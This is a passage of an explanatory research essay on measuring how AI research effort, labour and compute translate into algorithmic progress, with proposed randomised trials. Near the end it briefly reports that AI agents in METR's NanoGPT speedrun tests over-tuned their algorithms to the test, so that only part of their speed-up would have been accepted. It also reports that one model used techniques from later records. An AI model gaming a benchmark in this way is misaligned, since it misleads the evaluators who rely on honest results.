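The third reason is that the return on research varies. Suppose half of all firms have good projects they can't fund and a λ of 0.8, while the other half have a λ of 0.2. A tax credit that changes only the first group's research gives an estimate of 0.8, although the average is 0.5. Near the NIH's funding cutoff, the estimate could instead be below the average, because borderline proposals rank below most of those that win funding.

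### What carries over to AI

Growth-ratio estimates for AI assume that research effort caused all of the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The wartime data show how large an error that assumption can cause in a field where effort clearly matters. If research effort's share of AI progress were the same as experience's share of the cost decline in the three datasets, a growth ratio of 1 would correspond to an r of 0.67, 0.40 or 0.46, depending on the dataset.

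There is no particular reason to expect the same shares in AI. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, and their workers got better at repeating a task, whereas AI researchers look for new methods. But some AI progress comes from outside the measured effort, including ideas from neighbouring fields and gains that appear only when labs train larger models. The wartime comparison is useful mainly because it shows that effort can have a strong, real effect even when the growth ratio is one and a half to two and a half times too high.

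The close agreement between ordinary and instrumented estimates for medical research is weaker evidence about AI. The NIH commits its money through annual budgets and fixed rankings, while AI labs can redirect chips within weeks and investors can act on unpublished results. Funding that follows success should therefore inflate the estimate from an ordinary regression more in AI than in medicine. AI data also contain larger measurement errors, since analysts often have to guess how much of a lab's compute goes to research, and these errors push the estimate down. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a regression on AI labs could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

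The sizes of the estimated effects do not transfer to AI either. Patents, national productivity and factory costs differ from algorithmic efficiency, and the effects took years to appear. The estimate of r for the US economy is far below the published values for AI, which is a reason to doubt that one value holds across fields.

The war was informative largely because production fell as well as rose. AI research input has grown every year since the current boom began. If it fell for some reason other than disappointing AI progress, such as a financial crisis, it would be much easier to separate the effect of effort from a steady trend.

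## What laboratory data and randomised experiments could settle

A lab can learn what its research effort achieves without an outside shock such as a war or a financial crisis. Its spending decisions already provide some of that information, and it could get much of the rest by deliberately varying its research effort.

### What spending shares reveal

Suppose a lab spends $300 million a year on researchers and $700 million on compute for experiments. A 1% increase would cost $3 million for staff and $7 million for compute. If the lab gets as much research as it can for its money, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much research input as the last dollar spent on compute, since otherwise the lab would move money from one to the other. The extra compute therefore adds 7/3 times as much research input as the extra staff. If doubling both staff and compute doubles research input, a 1% rise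 in staff adds 0.3% and a 1% rise in compute adds 0.7%.

Like Douglas and Verstyuk's cost shares, a lab's budget shares avoid simultaneity bias but can't be used to estimate λ, so they can't be used to estimate r either. If a success doubles the lab's budget and the lab divides the new money as before, a 30/70 split stays 30/70. But a lab with a λ of 0.2 would divide its budget the same way as a lab with a λ of 0.9. Rising difficulty doesn't affect the split either, because it slows research equally however the lab divides its money.

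The size of the whole budget is more informative in principle. A lab that maximises the value of its progress minus its costs spends a fraction λ of the value of its progress. If it spends $1 billion on progress that it values at $2 billion, λ is 0.5. But outsiders don't know how labs value progress, and the calculation would only give the lab's belief about λ.

Spending shares are more useful for converting a combined return to labour and compute into a return to labour alone. Ho and Whitfill did this with OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59%. Compute's share rose to about 75% when the estimate counted only research staff, included their equity pay and covered a wider range of research costs. If r for both inputs together were 2, the return to labour alone would be 0.82 with a 59% compute share and 0.50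 with a 75% share.

Both figures assume that labs can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. Suppose a lab spends $500 million on staff and $500 million on chips, but would pay twice the going price for one more chip. Compute then contributes two-thirds of research input but only half of spending. Rapid hiring also has hidden costs. In an online discussion of the paper on compute bottlenecks, Whitfill agreed that these costs could bias the paper's estimate if they changed over time, and suggested controlling for earlier staff numbers.

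The share of research spending that goes to AI agents could also show how much improvements in those agents add to research. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research input by a percentage equal to that share multiplied by γ (gamma), which measures how much a point of capability is worth compared with running more agents. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If agents took 10% of research spending, each point would add 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at an r of 1, agents would have to take between half and all of the spending. The values of γ combine two studies of different tasks and older models, and no lab has published the agents' share.

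### Inferring what a lab expected

Regressions go wrong because labs know things about their prospects that analysts don't. A control function is a way of inferring that knowledge from what a firm does. Olley and Pakes introduced the best-known version in 1996, for estimating how capital and labour affect output:

1. Assume that, among firms with the same capital, those with higher productivity invest more.
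2. Turn the rule around, so that a firm's investment and capital together reveal its productivity.
3. Add a flexible function of investment and capital to the regression of output on labour. This holds productivity constant, and the remaining relation gives the effect of labour.
4. Estimate the effect of capital by using the fact that firms chose it before they learned of the latest change in productivity.

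Suppose two AI labs have equally good algorithms and the same number of chips, but one orders twice as many new chips. If the labs are otherwise alike, the larger order suggests that the lab placing it has better prospects, and an analyst could control for order size.

Research spending complicates the method because it changes future productivity. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu model a firm's productivity next year as an unknown function of this year's productivity and research spending, plus a surprise. They infer current productivity from purchases of labour and materials rather than from investment, because firms choose these inputs once they know how productive they are. They can then compare firms that were equally productive but spent different amounts on research. Since the surprise comes after the spending decision, it can't have caused the difference in spending.

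In industries with medium or high innovation, firms that did research accounted for 65% to 90% of productivity growth. The effect of research depended on how productive a firm already was, so one fixed λ may not describe every lab.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four labs, far too few to estimate a flexible function, whereas Doraszelski and Jaumandreu had data on 1,870 firms. The method's assumptions also fit AI labs badly. A lab may order more chips because investors are enthusiastic or a supplier has spare stock, and either would be wrongly counted as better prospects. The Spanish version assumes that firms choose staff to maximise this year's profit, which labs that accept large losses don't do. Labs can also move chips between projects within weeks, so in yearly data their effort responds to surprises that the method assumes came too late to affect it.

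### Records that labs could release

Labs can record their own expectations instead of inferring them. When a manager requests chips for a project, the lab could record what the manager predicted, how much compute the project received and how much efficiency it gained. A large lab runs many projects, so it could supply more observations than the whole industry does now. Analysts could compare projects that had the same predicted success but different budgets, especially where the budgets differed because of a scheduling conflict or a late delivery.

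Cunningham and colleagues' list of useful data mostly covers totals. They ask labs for training compute since 2024, algorithmic efficiency at several scales, and yearly research spending with a matching price index. They also want spending divided among staff, data, experiments and AI agents, with staff split by seniority and role (researcher or engineer). Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making standardised reports compulsory, because voluntary reporting is incomplete and existing rules either miss companies' internal use of AI or don't specify what to report.

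Spending totals, such as those in Anthropic's filing to sell shares, don't show why budgets changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, and R&D World puts the company's research and development spending in the same period at $9.74 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second wouldn't give compute's share of research spending, because some of the compute served customers.

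### Proposals for experiments

Random assignment prevents investment from responding to progress, because nobody can give more money to the teams that are doing well. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and experimental compute across teams, mainly to find out how easily one can replace the other. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers.

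The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose a manager answers 20%, 30% and 80%. The last answer implies a λ of log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85. If each input had the same proportional effect whatever the amount of the other, doubling both would add 56% (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). The manager's answer of 80% is higher, which means that extra researchers are worth more when they have extra compute.

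Such answers are easy to collect but imprecise. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to consider a future with abundant AI labour, and the resulting estimate was that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. Managers also formed their opinions during years when staff, compute and progress all rose together, so their answers could be confounded in the same way as the historical data.

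### A possible trial

To estimate r, a trial would have to vary the starting algorithm as well as the resources. Each team would spend 12 weeks reducing the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. The organisers would assign budgets by lot before the start and keep them fixed. At the end, they would rerun each team's algorithm on fresh data and at a larger scale. The table gives invented results.

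| Resources | Starting algorithm | Log growth of A in 12 weeks | What the comparison with the first row gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 researchers, normal compute | Older | 0.100 | |
| 4 researchers, normal compute | Older | 0.120 | Effect of labour alone: 0.26 |
| 2 researchers, double compute | Older | 0.120 | Effect of compute alone: 0.26 |
| 4 researchers, double compute | Older | 0.144 | λ for both together: 0.53 |
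| 2 researchers, normal compute | Newer, twice as efficient | 0.075 | β: 0.42 |

With these results, r is about 1.3 for labour and compute together but only about 0.6 for labour alone. Progress would accelerate if the number of chips grew along with AI labour and would gradually slow if it didn't.

The trial would need many teams. Suppose the organisers test all four combinations of resources with each of the two starting algorithms, making eight groups, and results from identical teams typically differ by about 30%. With 38 teams in each group, they would need 912 researchers, and the 95% interval for r would still run from about 0.8 to 1.7. At $150 an hour, three months' wages would come to about $66 million. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development spending for half a year, but few labs would give up that many researchers for that long.

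AI agents make larger trials possible. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many teams, or 1,216. If a run with basic resources costs $10,000, the whole trial would cost about $18 million. Agents are also the more relevant workers to study for forecasts of automated research.

The organisers would have to compare teams by the budgets they were assigned, not by what they spent. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs, even when the agent and model were the same. The paper points out that an agent may continue because its search is going well, which is reverse causality within a single run. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget completed their 40 experiments with methods that needed less compute, so low use didn't mean that an agent had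 given up.

### What researchers have tested so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly varied the amount of AI research effort and measured the effect on algorithmic efficiency. The list of research updates in METR's *Notes*, which runs to 16 November 2026, doesn't include one. Some trials have randomised access to AI assistants, but these measure how much the assistants help people rather than how progress responds to more research.

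METR's *Expenditure horizon* (July 2026) is the nearest substitute. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR estimated how many hours of work the improvements took. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six that together cut training time by 9.8%. For the rest, METR had a language model estimate the hours from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' recollections. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. That cost stayed roughly constant as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so METR calculates that β was close to zero, though it doubts that this would hold over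 a wider range.

A β of zero would make r infinite, so this result should be interpreted cautiously. Both contributors said that ideas were getting harder to find but that their own tools and intuition were improving. If an hour of their work became 50% more productive while A doubled, and progress is proportional to effort, a constant cost per improvement implies a β of 0.58. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. In the early months, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, mostly because contributors were importing techniques that other people had already developed, so including those months would make discoveries appear to get much harder.

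METR then ran six AI models on the problem, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. The models started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when retested, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR summarises each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement as the model. Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, but that figure would be $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

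These runs avoid most of the investment response because METR set the spending limit and its software pushed agents to continue when they tried to stop. But the runs don't isolate λ. An agent that has spent $2,000 instead of $1,000 has mostly worked for longer, on an algorithm from which it has already taken the easy gains, so the spending curve reflects both λ and β. Separating them would require comparing runs of equal length with different numbers of agents or chips.

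Other researchers have built most of what such a trial needs. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that counts everything agents use against a budget and stops them when it runs out, so an experimenter can change the budget and hold everything else fixed. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI researcher 40 hours on one chip and a separate agent to write the code, which separates skill at choosing experiments from programming skill. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) comes closest to a trial of effort, with a controlled study in which more research capacity improved average results but cost more, and the gains plateaued.

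Progress can plateau before ideas run out. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents made most of their gains early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours, when they were losing track of their work and repeating similar experiments. An analyst who mistook this for rising difficulty would overestimate β. A simple check would be to give the improved algorithm to a fresh agent; if progress resumed, the first agent had caused the plateau.

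### From small trials to frontier research

Short trials measure λ better than β. If β is 0.5 and a team raises A by 10%, its pace falls by less than 5%, which variation between teams would hide. Giving teams different starting algorithms solves this only if they don't know the later improvements. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 openly applied techniques from later records. Such knowledge makes progress from old algorithms look too easy, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of r too low. Labs could avoid the problem by using unpublished algorithms that neither the agents nor the researchers have seen.

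Findings can also spread between teams, which lowers the estimate of λ just as copying between labs does. Organisers can isolate AI agents more easily than they can isolate human colleagues. But an experiment with isolated teams doesn't measure the duplication of work across a whole field, which λ should include. Going from two researchers to four may help much more than going from 2,000 to 4,000. To measure the effect of crowding, a lab would have to randomise resources across whole research areas and let people within each area share their findings.

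Small tasks may not represent frontier research either. The NanoGPT model has 124 million parameters, and a trial with models this small would miss improvements that help only in large training runs. Work on small models can still produce important ideas, such as Muon, a training method that contributors first developed for NanoGPT and that is now widely used. Agents may also tune an algorithm too closely to the test. METR estimates that the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the speed-up that the two best agents achieved.

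The best trials would therefore take place inside leading labs, but those labs would decide which results to publish. A lab that is raising money has reason to release evidence of high returns, while a lab facing regulation may prefer to release evidence that progress will slow. METR sees a similar bias in reports of AI contributions to research, which mostly describe successes. A lab could reduce suspicion of selective publication by publishing the trial's design in advance and letting an outside group release the results, whatever they are.
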